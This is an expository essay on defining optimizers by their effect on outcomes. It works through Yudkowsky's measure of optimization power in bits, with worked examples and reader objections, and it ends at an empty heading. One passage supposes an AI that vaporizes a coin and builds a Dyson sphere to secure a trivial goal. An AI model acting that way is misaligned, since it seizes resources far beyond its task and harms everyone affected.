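# Defining an optimizer by its effect on outcomes in a search space

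## What it means to define an optimizer by its effect

In one line of work on agents and artificial intelligence, an optimizer is anything that makes outcomes rank higher in some ordering than they would without it. The definition leaves open how the optimizer does this, so a chess player, a chess program and natural selection can all qualify. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, set out the idea on the blog Overcoming Bias in autumn 2008. He preferred the term "optimization process" because some of the things he wanted to cover, such as natural selection or the economy behind a nuclear power plant, are hard to picture as a single agent.

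### The drive to the airport

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky gives the example of visiting a distant city where a local friend offers to drive him to the airport. He doesn't know the neighborhood, so he can't predict which way the friend will go at each intersection, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport. He would make the same prediction if the friend lived in another part of town and had to take a completely different route.

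Most prediction works differently from the passenger's. An astronomer predicts where a planet will be by starting from the present positions of the major bodies and running a model forward. Some simple systems allow a shortcut. If a coin starts at heads and turns over once a minute, anyone can work out its face after a hundred minutes without working through each flip, but the same shortcut gives the face at minute 37 just as easily. The passenger's model predicts the end of the trip but nothing about the middle, and it does not need the starting point as an input. It does need some facts about the driver, namely that he wants his passenger to make the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough to follow one.

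The same post applies this to chess. A weak player trying to guess Garry Kasparov's next move can only look for the best move he can see, so he would guess the same move for a lesser grandmaster in the same position. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore changes his forecast of the result but not of the moves. He puts more probability on final positions that count as wins for Kasparov, and a game can refute that prediction.

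One reader replied under the post that this isn't strange, since every control system behaves this way. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The reply is fair, and it makes the airport drive somewhat less mysterious. But the main observation, that the result stays the same while the actions vary, still holds, and the thermostat extends it to a device that nobody would say has a mind.

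### The three parts of the description

To describe other systems in the same way, an observer has to specify what counts as better (a utility function, or just a preference ordering), what the possibilities were (the search space), and what steps were available (the primitive actions). This three-part wording comes from another reader's comment on the airport post, not from Yudkowsky. The comment listed the utility function, the "search space compression" and the "primitive action set" as the only variables. Yudkowsky's posts of that autumn mainly use the ordering and the space, while actions appear in his examples as turns or legal moves.

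A small problem shows how the parts fit together. A car stands at a corner in a town with a regular street grid, facing north. At every corner the driver chooses left, right or straight on, and then drives one block. He has time for three blocks, and the supermarket lies two blocks north and one block east. The primitive actions are the three choices. A plan is a sequence of three of them, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 plans, and exactly three of those end at the supermarket:

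- right, left, straight
- straight, right, left
- straight, straight, right

The simplest ordering for this problem ranks the supermarket first and all other corners equally below it. A driver who picked his turns at random would reach the supermarket one time in nine.

The search space here can be the set of plans or the set of outcomes, and the choice changes the figure. The 27 plans lead to only 15 different corners, because several plans end in the same place. The supermarket is therefore 1/15 of the outcomes, although 1/9 of the plans reach it. Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008) uses the term just as broadly, for a space of possible futures when the task is planning or possible designs when the task is invention.

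Real search spaces are much larger. Ten blocks instead of three give 59,049 plans. In *Aiming at the Target* (2008), Yudkowsky puts the number of legal positions on a full-sized Go board at roughly 10 to the power 180, with more than 300 legal moves per turn early in the game, nearly all of them foolish for a player who wants to win. His example of a design space is the set of ways to arrange the roughly 10 to the power 29 atoms in a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of these arrangements is a vehicle of any kind. A few would be faster and safer than the Corolla, so the car is not optimal, but it is still heavily optimized because its designers had to find a tiny region of the space to get a working car at all.

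This vocabulary belongs to state-space search, a standard topic in computer science. According to *State Spaces*, a section of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, a search problem has a set of states, a start state, the actions available in each state, a function that gives the new state after an action, and a goal, which is a test that is true or false for each state. University of Cambridge's *Problem Solving by Search* uses the word "operator" for the rule that gives the states reachable with one action, and adds a cost for each path. The course slides for MIT's *6.034 Artificial Intelligence* (2004) define a solution as a sequence of actions that takes the world from the initial state to a goal state. In the driving problem, a state is a corner together with the direction the car faces, the operators are the three choices, and the goal test is true at the supermarket.

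Yudkowsky's description differs from the textbook's in two ways. The textbook's goal test sorts states into two classes, while Yudkowsky's ordering can have any number of ranks, so a near miss can rank above a complete failure. More importantly, Yudkowsky has an observer apply the textbook's terms from outside, to a process that may contain no list of states or goal test, whereas in the textbook a programmer writes down the problem and a program searches for the answer.

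### Orderings, utilities, probabilities and bits

An outcome is one possible final state of the part of the world being judged. How much it includes depends on what the observer wants to judge. As Yudkowsky points out, an empty supermarket is at the same spot on the street map as a full one, but a hungry driver would not bother going to the empty one, so the two are different outcomes for him.

A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better without specifying by how much. Yudkowsky writes one as A < B ~ C < D ~ E, which means that B and C are equally good and better than A, and D and E are equally good and better still. Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), which builds on Yudkowsky's posts, allows ties but requires that any two outcomes be comparable and that the ranking be transitive, so if X ranks below Y and Y below Z, then X ranks below Z. Altair adds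 that the ordering need not be anybody's preference. For example, when a computer minimizes a function, smaller values rank higher.

The conditions exclude some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people in everyday life often lack complete preferences and do not need them. In biology, one allele (a variant of a gene) can outcompete a second, which outcompetes a third, which outcompetes the first. Yudkowsky accepts in *Optimization* (2008) that nobody can interpret a system as optimizing while it goes through such a cycle.

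A utility function gives each outcome a number that also expresses how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose the driver ranks the supermarket above a corner shop and the corner shop above finding everything closed. The numbers 10, 9 and 0 fit that ranking, and so do 10, 1 and 0. *How Not to be Stupid*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that many numberings represent the same ranking. But they can lead to different choices when the driver has to gamble. An even chance of the supermarket or nothing has an expected utility of 5 on both scales, so he should choose the certain corner shop if its utility is 9 and take the gamble if it is 1. Adding 100 to every number, or doubling them all, would change none of his choices, so the zero and the unit are still arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

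A probability distribution divides a total of 1 among the outcomes. For the driver who turns at random, the supermarket has probability 1/9, and the corner three blocks due north has probability 1/27 because only one plan leads there. The baseline distribution describes what would happen if the optimizer were absent or inactive. Altair treats the choice of distribution as a decision about what the observer wants to measure, since a result can only be surprising relative to some expectation.

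In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposes defining optimization power as the improbability, in bits, of doing at least as well as the actual outcome under the baseline distribution. A probability of 1/2 is one bit, 1/4 is two and 1/8 is three, so each further bit halves the probability. The random driver's 1/9 is about 3.2 bits, and Yudkowsky gives the example of 20 bits for a target of about one in a million. Bits are convenient because the raw figures soon become unmanageable. In the same post, he remarks that it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to match a Shakespeare play.

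### Effect and mechanism

The main alternative is to define an optimizer by its internal workings, for example as a system that searches through candidate solutions and compares them against an objective it represents internally. To apply that definition, an observer has to inspect the system's internals or at least make a good guess about them. A definition by effect requires only the outcome, an ordering of possible outcomes, and a baseline.

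Natural selection passes a test by effect, though it would fail most tests for an internal objective. Altair describes it as decentralized, with no target written down anywhere, yet clearly unlike the ordinary random chemistry of a planet's surface. Richard Kennaway gave another example in a comment on *Aiming at the Target*, where he objected to Yudkowsky's talk of planning. He had written a simulated robot that walked over uneven ground and hunted food particles, and he knew that it did not plan, learn, remember or predict. He also denied that it optimized. By the effect definition it does optimize, even without a plan, provided it ends up with more food than it would have with its controls switched off.

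In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls that around 2002 he contrasted human intelligence, which has foresight, with natural selection, which has none. An unfinished science-fiction story then gave him a third case. Its plot depended on a physical effect that was neither a mind nor a product of evolution, yet narrowly constrained which outcomes could happen. He looked for what all three cases had in common, which led him to the broad definition "a process that squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

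He preferred this to the more familiar statement that intelligence achieves goals, because he regarded "goal" as a mentalistic word. People who hear it picture an agent that wants something, and start discussing whether the agent might see that its goal is foolish and choose a better one. Such questions have no obvious counterpart for a physical process that narrows the future. His practical concern was artificial intelligence. He argues in *Optimization* that if a machine's actions wipe out humanity, people are just as dead even if someone insists that the machine is merely mechanical and not really intelligent.

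Yudkowsky has continued to define optimizers by their effects. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but people group them together because each turns some other form of energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a human brain, the stock market and the chess program Stockfish also differ inside and can be grouped by what they do. They add that steering has a free parameter, the destination. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled and still work toward contrary ends, so an observer who doesn't know the destination can't tell good steering from bad.

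The breadth has a cost, which the driving problem already showed when the same arrival came out as one in nine or one in fifteen. A verdict by effect depends on what the observer puts into it. To judge a particular system, the observer has to settle several questions. A trial calculation comes first, because it shows which choices the figure depends on:

1. How improbable was a result at least this good? For a provisional ordering and baseline, the answer is a figure in bits.
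2. Do the provisional choices hold up? That depends on which outcomes were possible, which actions were available, and what would have happened without the system. A driver who turns at random is one baseline for the trip, and a car that stays parked is another.
3. Does it matter how much better the result was? If so, a ranking is too coarse and the observer needs a utility function.
4. Would the system have reached the same result after a disturbance? A driver who knows the destination can get around a closed street, while one who only follows a list of turns cannot.
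5. Which part of the system did the work? Candidates for the airport drive include the friend, the car and whoever put up the road signs.
6. What was the system optimizing for? The passenger knew about the flight, but a stranger watching the car would have to infer the destination from its behavior.
7. Does a plain physical explanation do just as well? Yudkowsky denied that stars are optimization processes, and some of his first readers disagreed.
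8. Does the result show intelligence? Money and machinery also bring about unlikely results, which is one reason why Yudkowsky reserved the word for "efficient cross-domain optimization".

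## Calculating optimization power from a preference ordering

To calculate optimization power, the observer ranks the possible outcomes, adds up the baseline probability of every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one the system achieved, and takes the negative base-two logarithm of the total. If p is the baseline distribution and x is the outcome achieved, then:

OP(x) = −log₂ ( sum of p(y) over all outcomes y that rank at least as high as x )

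In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky divides the number of states at least as good as the actual one by the total number of states. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) point out in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that counting fails when there are infinitely many outcomes. They always add up the baseline probabilities of the outcomes at least as good as the actual one, including that outcome and any tied with it. The two methods agree when all outcomes are equally likely. For example, achieving the second best of eight such outcomes hits two eighths of the space, which is two bits by either method.

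The score is never negative. The worst outcome scores zero because every outcome is at least as good, so a system that reliably made things worse would score zero unless the observer reversed the ordering. The highest possible score depends only on the baseline probability of the top rank.

### Ten switches

Suppose a panel has ten switches, more switches on is better, and without an optimizer all 1,024 settings are equally likely.

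| Switches on | Settings with exactly that many on | Settings at least as good | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10.00 |
| 9 | 10 | 11 | 6.54 |
| 8 | 45 | 56 | 4.19 |
| 7 | 120 | 176 | 2.54 |
| 6 | 210 | 386 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 252 | 638 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 210 | 848 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 120 | 968 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 45 | 1,013 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,023 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 1 | 1,024 | 0 |

Ten settings have exactly nine switches on, one for each switch that could be off. Adding the setting with all ten on makes 11 out of 1,024, or about one in 93, and log₂(1024/11) is about 6.54 bits. Turning on the last switch adds 3.46 bits, while going from five switches to six adds only 0.72. These differences depend only on how many settings rank at least as high, not on how much value the tenth switch adds.

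A different ordering changes the scores of the same settings. Suppose the observer reads the panel as a ten-digit binary number and ranks larger numbers higher. Turning off only the last switch gives the second-largest number, which scores nine bits. If only the first switch is off, 513 of the 1,024 settings are at least as good, so the score is about one bit.

Nobody could fill in such a table for most real problems. Yudkowsky accepts this and treats the measure as a standard to compare cruder methods against, much as people use Bayesian updating as an ideal without updating over all hypotheses.

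### The score of an action

When an action may lead to several outcomes, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel score it by averaging the outcomes' scores, weighted by each outcome's probability given the action. If pulling a lever turns on all ten switches with probability 0.75 and otherwise leaves one off, its score is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6.54, or about 9.1 bits.

The average score separates a system's usual performance from its luck. A panel with random settings will have all ten switches on once in 1,024 trials, and that trial scores ten bits, the same as if somebody had set the switches deliberately.

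Averaging adds a measure of how much better one outcome is than another, which the ordering does not contain. A lever that turns on either ten switches or five, with equal chances, averages 5.34 bits. A lever that always turns on eight scores 4.19 bits, although it turns on more switches on average (8 against 7.5). Whether the first lever is the better choice depends on how much the extra switches are worth, which takes a utility function to express.

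### Adding scores together

Scores add across independent problems. Suppose a system works on two problems whose results are independent under the baseline. The probability of doing at least as well on both is the product of the two probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If the probabilities are 1/4 (two bits) and 1/8 (three bits), the joint probability is 1/32 (five bits).

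One reader of Yudkowsky's post noticed that, oddly, a machine's score grows when it is run again, although the machine is no stronger. If a puzzle has eight equally likely states, a machine that always leaves it in the single best state scores three bits in one run. The probability of reaching that state twice by chance is 1/64, so two runs score six bits. Dividing by the number of runs gives three bits again, which measures the machine's strength rather than the total optimization it has done. Yudkowsky makes a related point about IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. Its programmers did the optimization once, but an observer who scores its play has to score every game separately.

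Scores also add only if the observer judges each part separately. The table gives 6.54 bits for a panel with nine of its ten switches on, although the switches are independent and each one that is on scores one bit by itself. Adding those scores gives nine bits, which counts only the two settings in which those same nine switches are on. Under the panel's ordering, every setting with at least nine switches on counts. When a better result in one place can make up for a worse result in another, more outcomes count as equally good, and the joint score falls below the sum.

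Statisticians have met the same problem. A p-value is the probability, if some hypothesis and its background assumptions are true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Sander Greenland and Zad Rafi call its negative base-two logarithm the S-value. The S-value equals Yudkowsky's score if the hypothesis is the baseline and more extreme results are those that rank higher. Their paper *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values* (2020) corrects their earlier drafts, which had called S-values additive across independent studies. The combined evidence is weaker than the sum because chance contributes to every study's S-value. By their method, two results of four bits each combine to about 5.3 bits, since a pair of chance results totals at least eight bits about once in 39 tries.

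### The average score without an optimizer

A system that does nothing also has a positive average score, because its results come from the baseline, where some scores are positive and none are negative.

To find the average, let u be the baseline probability of doing at least as well as the actual result. If the ranks are fine enough, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, one result in ten lands in the best tenth. The average score is the integral of −log₂(u) from 0 to 1, which is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. Greenland and Rafi give the same figure for the average S-value of a valid test when the tested hypothesis is true.

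The average is lower when the ranks are coarser. A coin flip where heads is better scores one bit half the time and zero otherwise, so it averages half a bit. Eight equally likely outcomes with no ties average 1.09 bits. The ten switches average 1.08 bits when having more switches on is better. Each setting has a probability below one in a thousand, but the average is still low because 252 settings share the rank "five on". If the observer ranks all 1,024 settings without ties, as in the binary-number ordering, the average rises to 1.44 bits. The average therefore reaches that limit only if no single rank is likely, which is a stronger condition than no single outcome being likely.

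An extra 1.44 bits hardly matters for a score of 20 bits, but it matters a good deal when an observer adds up many small scores. A hundred panels that nobody has touched will total about 108 bits on average. Greenland and Rafi recount that the statistician I. J. Good corrected for this by subtracting the expected contribution of chance from each score. Greenland and Rafi chose not to, because the subtraction makes small scores negative.

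### Surprise as evidence

Yudkowsky describes his measure as how surprised an observer would be by the result if no optimizer were present. Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, suggest picturing s bits of surprise as s heads in a row from a fair coin. A p-value of 0.05, the customary threshold for statistical significance, is 4.32 bits, barely more surprising than four heads in a row. Nine switches out of ten is more surprising than six heads in a row but less surprising than seven.

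Yudkowsky also claims that the measure "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", so that highly optimized events are strong evidence for an optimizer. A reader replied that this repeats the fault of p-values. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds that an optimizer is present by the ratio of the actual result's probability with an optimizer to its probability without one. Yudkowsky's score uses only the hypothesis of no optimizer, and it replaces the probability of the actual result with the probability of everything at least as good. In the reader's example, the observer knows that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, so a ten-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance produces one that good only once in 1,024 trials.

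In the ten-switch example, an outcome with nine switches on scores 6.54 bits, but whether it is evidence for or against the presence of an optimizer depends on what kind of optimizer might be present. Exactly nine switches come on by chance with probability 10/1,024, or about 1 in 102. Suppose the only possible optimizer is very reliable, turning on all ten switches 999 times in a thousand and nine switches the remaining time. Finding nine on is then about ten times as likely without the optimizer as with it. Suppose instead that the possible optimizer is erratic and equally likely to leave any number of switches on, from none to ten. Its chance of leaving nine on is 1 in 11, so the same result is about nine times as likely with it as without it.

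The reader accepted the inference if an optimizer is equally likely to achieve any number of bits, but thought Yudkowsky should state that assumption. Even when a high score favors an optimizer, it can overstate the evidence. Greenland and Rafi cite a bound from earlier statistical work that holds for a restricted class of rival hypotheses. Under this bound, a p-value of 0.05 can raise the odds against the tested hypothesis by a factor of at most 2.46, and a score of ten bits can raise them by at most about 54. If a rival hypothesis outside that class had predicted exactly the best of 1,024 settings, the odds in its favor would rise by a factor of 1,024.

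I think the objection succeeds against the claim about evidence but leaves the measure itself standing.

Rafi and Greenland hold that an S-value measures only information against a hypothesis, not support for a rival. *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026) describes it as the degree to which data depart from what the analyst's model would lead one to expect, and says that it does not show the model to be true or false. Yudkowsky's score can be read the same way, as the distance between a result and the baseline. To infer that an optimizer is present, observers also need some idea of what optimizers are likely to produce, and an ordering they did not choose to fit the result. For example, any sequence of thirty coin flips would score 30 bits under an ordering that ranks it first.

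Garrett Baker raised a different worry in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. If the score measures surprise, an observer who understands a machine well should give it a lower score, and someone who knew everything would find no optimizers. Another commenter answered that the observer has to ask how surprising the result would be if no optimizer were present, whatever he actually believes. A third comment illustrates this with a robot that tidies a room. If its builder puts the chance of the room being tidy without the robot at 1 in 2,048, a tidy room scores 11 bits. Studying the robot's design doesn't lower that score, but growing more confident that the room would have stayed untidy without the robot raises it. The answer works as long as the observer can specify the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the robot.

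### Identical bits and a pleasant song

The philosopher Toby Ord objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that the score doesn't correctly measure the difficulty of tasks. He compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In one, all the bits must be the same, and in the other, they must form an MP3 file that sounds like a nice song.

Only two strings of ten million bits have all their bits identical, all zeros and all ones. If every string is equally likely under the baseline, the probability of producing one of them is 2 in 2 to the power 10,000,000, so the score is 9,999,999 bits. Many more strings are pleasant songs, so a song scores less. Yet a few lines of code can produce the identical bits in almost no time. Composing the song takes far more work, and Ord thought that more of that work was due to intelligence. He also asked whether the score depends only on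 the sizes of the solution space and the problem space. It does when all strings are equally likely. A ten-million-bit answer to a very hard route-planning problem would also score 9,999,999 bits if exactly two strings were acceptable.

Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because a person sees the pattern at once and can imagine a short program that prints it. Inventing that program is part of the work, but it takes a human no noticeable effort. A solver limited to trying random strings and learning only whether each one succeeded would find the identical bits harder to find than a song. He asked Ord to imagine a mind that finds it very easy to sing MP3s but struggles to turn the overall test into a rule for each bit.

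Yudkowsky considers impressiveness less basic than optimization power because it depends on facts about people. *Measuring Optimization Power* argues that humans take their own abilities for granted when they judge a solution. An answer that comes to them easily seems probable and therefore unremarkable, even if a chimpanzee could hardly find it. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that many people said artificial intelligence had made no progress because programs still found worse solutions than the ones people considered obvious. People also tend to give a program's many solutions no more credit in total than they would give for writing the program.

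Researchers had recently solved checkers with a program that provably plays correctly from the standard starting position. Yudkowsky counted this program as an optimizer, and as the most powerful one possible for checkers, though not necessarily the most efficient. He argued that if a known, mechanical solution meant that a game needed no optimization, then checkers would need none, and chess would look just as trivial to a sufficiently advanced mind.

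The reply shows that the measure is consistent, but much of Ord's point still holds. A higher score does not mean that a task was harder for any particular solver, and real solvers can usually do better than submit random strings to a tester. Comparing difficulty requires considering the solver's methods and the time and computation they take, which the formula leaves out.

### The AI that guards a coin

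Another reader gave an example with enormous effort and a very low score. An AI's only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures the star's energy, and uses the power to keep searching the universe for signs that it was tricked and the coin still exists. By Yudkowsky's measure, this AI scores slightly less than one bit, because without it the coin would have had slightly more than an even chance of not landing heads, counting the tiny chance of landing on its edge.

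The figure is low because the ordering has only two ranks, and no amount of effort can raise the score above the improbability of the top rank. The extra precautions also add almost nothing to the average score. If vaporizing the coin is 99% certain to work and the Dyson sphere makes success practically certain, the sphere adds about a hundredth of a bit.

An observer who ranked futures by how much of the star's light the machinery captures would calculate a very large score for the same AI, because a Dyson sphere is extremely unlikely to appear unless something builds it. An AI that scores only one bit for the coin may therefore still have changed much of the rest of the world.

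## Choosing the outcomes, the actions and the baseline

A panel with nine of its ten switches on scored 6.54 bits because the observer treated each of the 1,024 settings as a separate outcome and gave them all the same probability. Other assumptions about the panel lead to very different scores, although the result and the ordering stay the same:

| Assumption about the panel without an optimizer | Probability of nine or more switches on | Score in bits |
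|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 settings are equally likely | 11/1,024 | 6.54 |
| All eleven counts, from zero to ten, are equally likely | 2/11 | 2.46 |
| Each switch is on with probability 0.9, independently | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Each switch is on with probability 0.1, independently | 9 in a billion | 26.7 |
| A master switch turns all ten on or all ten off, with equal chances | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| All ten start off, and nine random flips follow | 0.0036 | 8.11 |

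### Which outcomes to count

Suppose the observer records only how many switches are on and treats the eleven possible counts as equally likely. Two of them, nine and ten, are at least as good as the result, so the score is log₂(11/2), or 2.46 bits. This is about four bits lower because the observer gives "ten on" the same weight as "five on", although 252 settings have five switches on and only one has ten.

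Merging tied outcomes never changes the score as long as the observer adds up their probabilities. For example, if the observer records only the number of switches that are on, and gives each count the combined probability of its settings, a result with nine switches on still scores 6.54 bits. Merging outcomes of different ranks can change the score. An observer who can't tell eight from nine has to include all 56 settings with at least eight switches on, which lowers the score to 4.19 bits.

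Extra detail can also distort the score. Suppose a screen lights up only when all ten switches are on and then shows one of a thousand messages. If each message counts as a separate outcome and all outcomes are equally likely, 1,010 of the 2,023 outcomes are at least as good as having nine switches on, and the score drops to one bit. Including impossible outcomes can raise the score. Adding 1,024 settings in which the panel has turned to dust, all ranked last, to the original 1,024 gives 7.54 bits. Neither distortion occurs if the probabilities come from what would actually happen, because the thousand messages then share the probability of one setting and the dust settings have probability zero.

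When outcomes vary continuously, the observer can't count them and has to choose a scale. Suppose a dart lands within a tenth of the board's radius from the center. If all distances from the center are equally likely, the throw scores 3.3 bits. If all points on the board are equally likely, it scores 6.6 bits, because the circle within that distance has a hundredth of the board's area.

Some search spaces have no limit. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of looking for the shortest program that performs some task, where the space is all possible programs. He added that setting a limit doesn't solve the problem, because the limit often has nothing to do with how difficult the task is. Someone trying to compress the human genome is probably no worse off searching all programs under ten gigabytes than all programs under one gigabyte. But if all programs are equally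 likely, the higher limit adds about 72 billion bits to the score for finding the same program.

A simpler machine shows the same effect. It has to print a whole number, smaller numbers are better, and it prints 0. With a ten-digit printer it scores about 33 bits, and with a twenty-digit printer about 66. With no limit on the digits, the score would be infinite. If there were still no limit but larger numbers were better, every answer, whether 3 or a million, would score zero, because only finitely many numbers are worse than any given one.

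Infinitely many whole numbers can't all be equally likely, because their probabilities couldn't add up to 1, so the baseline has to favor some of them. Another reader suggested a Solomonoff prior, which gives shorter programs more weight. If each bit of a program is chosen by a coin flip, and the machine detects when the program is complete, any particular 20-bit program has a probability of about one in a million, however many longer programs exist. This makes the score finite but dependent on the machine's programming language, which the observer also has to choose.

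### Which actions were available

Suppose all ten switches start off and the system can make only three flips. The best possible result is then three on. Measured against random settings, that result scores only 0.08 bits, so a system that did as well as it could looks almost useless.

The observer can compare the result with the results of other sequences of three flips. There are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 sequences. In 720 of them, the flips are on three different switches, which leaves three on. The other 280 flip some switch more than once and leave only one on. The score is log₂(1,000/720), or 0.47 bits, which is still low because the task is easy. The task is much harder with nine flips, because random sequences leave nine switches on only about 3.6 times in a thousand. Success then scores 8.11 bits, more than it does against random settings.

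These figures depend on the exact list of primitive actions. If the system can't flip the same switch twice, every sequence of three flips succeeds and the score is zero. If it can repeat flips and also skip a turn, there are 1,331 sequences, of which the same 720 succeed. The score is then 0.89 bits, nearly double what it is when the system can repeat flips but not skip, even though skipping never helps it succeed.

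Outside such puzzles, it can be hard to decide which actions were available. A reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined the village idiot being told the password to an enormous abandoned bank account, which would let him bring about far more than Einstein could. If the primitive actions are keystrokes, both men have the same ones, and typing the right account number and password by chance is extremely improbable. If the primitive actions are things each man knows how to do, logging in is a single action for the idiot and isn't available to Einstein.

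In the sixth of his notes on the measure, Yudkowsky suggests comparing a plan with all possible plans by asking how improbable it is for a plan to have such a high expected utility. To answer, the observer needs a utility function as well as an ordering, and needs to know the probable consequences of each plan, either from superior knowledge or from repeated trials.

For example, suppose each flip works only 90% of the time and every switch that is on is worth the same. The 720 plans that flip three different switches then have an expected result of 2.7 switches on, and every other plan has a lower expected result. Each of the 720 scores 0.47 bits as a plan, even when two flips fail and only one switch comes on, because a plan's score measures how good the choice was, regardless of luck.

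Comparing plans also partly resolves a puzzle about two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores far higher if the baseline covers all possible worlds. If the baseline is a random press of one of the two, the first button scores one bit and the second scores zero. Most of the improbability then comes from the existence of the first button, which the person who pressed it may have had nothing to do with.

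### What would have happened anyway

If each switch is on with probability 0.9 without an optimizer, nine or more are on about 74% of the time, so nine on scores only 0.44 bits and all ten on scores 1.52. If each switch is on with probability 0.1, nine on scores 26.7 bits. The score also depends on how the switches vary together. If a master switch turns all ten on or off together, and each is on half the time as in the original example, nine on scores one bit instead of 6.54.

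An observer who knows nothing about a system might treat every outcome as equally likely. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Altair suggests that an observer who knows something should choose the maximum-entropy distribution, the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts. If the observer knows only that nine switches are on in an average trial, this rule gives the baseline in which each switch has a 0.9 probability of being on. Knowing this average therefore lowers the score from 6.54 bits under the uniform baseline to 0.44 bits.

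Altair's examples come from an imaginary planet covered in fog. Space probes that land there tend to roll far from their landing spots and end up close together, because the ground is full of craters. An observer who knows about a crater expects a probe to roll to the bottom, while one who sees only fog expects it to stay roughly where it landed. Suppose the first observer gives the bottom a probability of 95% and the second gives it 0.1%. A probe that ends up there scores 0.07 bits for the first observer and about ten bits for the second.

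His other example is a rocket that carries samples from the planet back to Earth. Under one baseline, the samples are equally likely to be anywhere in a region of space containing both planets. A second includes only outcomes that release the energy in the rocket's fuel, and a third includes only orbits that have this energy and pass through the launch site. The more the observer assumes about the rocket, the less surprising its return becomes. Altair concludes that there is not always an objective way to choose a baseline.

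For many purposes, the natural baseline is what would happen without the system. The builder of the tidying robot used this baseline to get 11 bits. But "without the robot" can mean several things. The score is one bit if the owner would otherwise have tidied the room half the time, and 0.15 bits if the alternative is a human cleaner who succeeds nine times in ten.

Another possible baseline is to leave the robot in the room and send random signals to its motors. This separates skill from physical means, because the random robot has the same wheels and arms. For a person paralyzed by a nerve injury, the comparison would likewise be between the signals the brain sends and others it could have sent. But this baseline works only for systems with a clear output, and the outputs of a forest fire or natural selection are hard to identify.

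A baseline of random output can also lead to much worse outcomes than one of inactivity. A car with randomly moving controls hits things and a parked car doesn't, so a driver who merely avoids crashes looks skillful only against the random baseline. The three-block drive to the supermarket scores 3.2 bits against a baseline of random turns. If the baseline is a parked car, which never gets there, the score is infinite unless the observer allows for some small chance that it arrives, for example by being towed.

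Using the system's absence as the baseline also makes outcomes harder to compare. A tidy room with a robot in it and a tidy room without one are slightly different outcomes, and the first can't happen if there is no robot. To compare them, the builder has to ignore the robot's presence and rank them as equally good. That is reasonable for a small machine in a corner, but much less so for a system that has changed nearly everything around it, because hardly any outcome with that system has a counterpart without it.

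### A fact about the world or about the observer

If the baseline is a set of beliefs, two people with different beliefs will give the same robot different scores. Some critics find this strange because they think optimization should be a property of the robot. One of them compared this to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "there is an atom here" predicts the world. The reply was that optimization itself is a system's movement up an ordering, and the bits only measure it, as length measures an object. Another critic still felt there was a difference, because an object's length doesn't seem to depend on anyone's expectations.

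*Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (2022) raises a related puzzle. People think of an optimizer as something that hits a small target, and probability is the natural measure of size. But if the system is optimizing for the target, the target is likely, and so it isn't small. The observer can resolve this by scoring the target only by its probability without the system. A tidy room then counts as a small target because it is unlikely without the robot, even though it is likely with it.

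Even if we keep them apart, the measure still depends on the observer's ignorance. If the builder knew every detail of the room, and the laws of physics left nothing to chance, the builder would know for certain whether the room would be tidy without the robot. The probability would be one or zero, so the score for a tidy room would be zero or infinite. Complete knowledge therefore wouldn't eliminate every optimizer, contrary to some critics' fears, but it would eliminate every score between zero and infinity. An 11-bit score requires either uncertainty about the room or a range of different rooms.

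Another criticism is that the measure can ignore how hard an outcome is to achieve. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but if the baseline makes all conceivable states of the world equally likely, having a taco scores the same in both places. A baseline that takes the location into account can correct this. If the chance of having a taco is one in four in Berkeley and one in 4,096 in the desert, having one scores two bits in Berkeley and twelve in the desert. The critic who raised the example replied that working out these chances is most of the problem, since they already reflect what makes a task easy or hard.

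Even a well-chosen baseline can leave out part of a problem's difficulty. In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader compared climbing a single hill with finding the highest peak in a mountain range. If both landscapes are the same size, a random point is equally likely to be the top of either, so reaching the top earns the same score in both. But always walking uphill is enough on the single hill, while in the range it can leave a climber stuck on a lower peak. He proposed averaging an optimizer's score over a whole class of landscapes, so that a climber who can find the highest peak would score above one who only walks uphill.

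One proposal tries to remove the observer from the measure by using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes something exactly. It counts a system as objectively optimized if the complexity of its state falls. Its proponent was still working out the mathematics. One possible difficulty is that, in the example of the ten switches, "all on" and "all off" have equally short descriptions, although one is the best setting and the other the worst.

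### Removing an agent that the observer has not yet found

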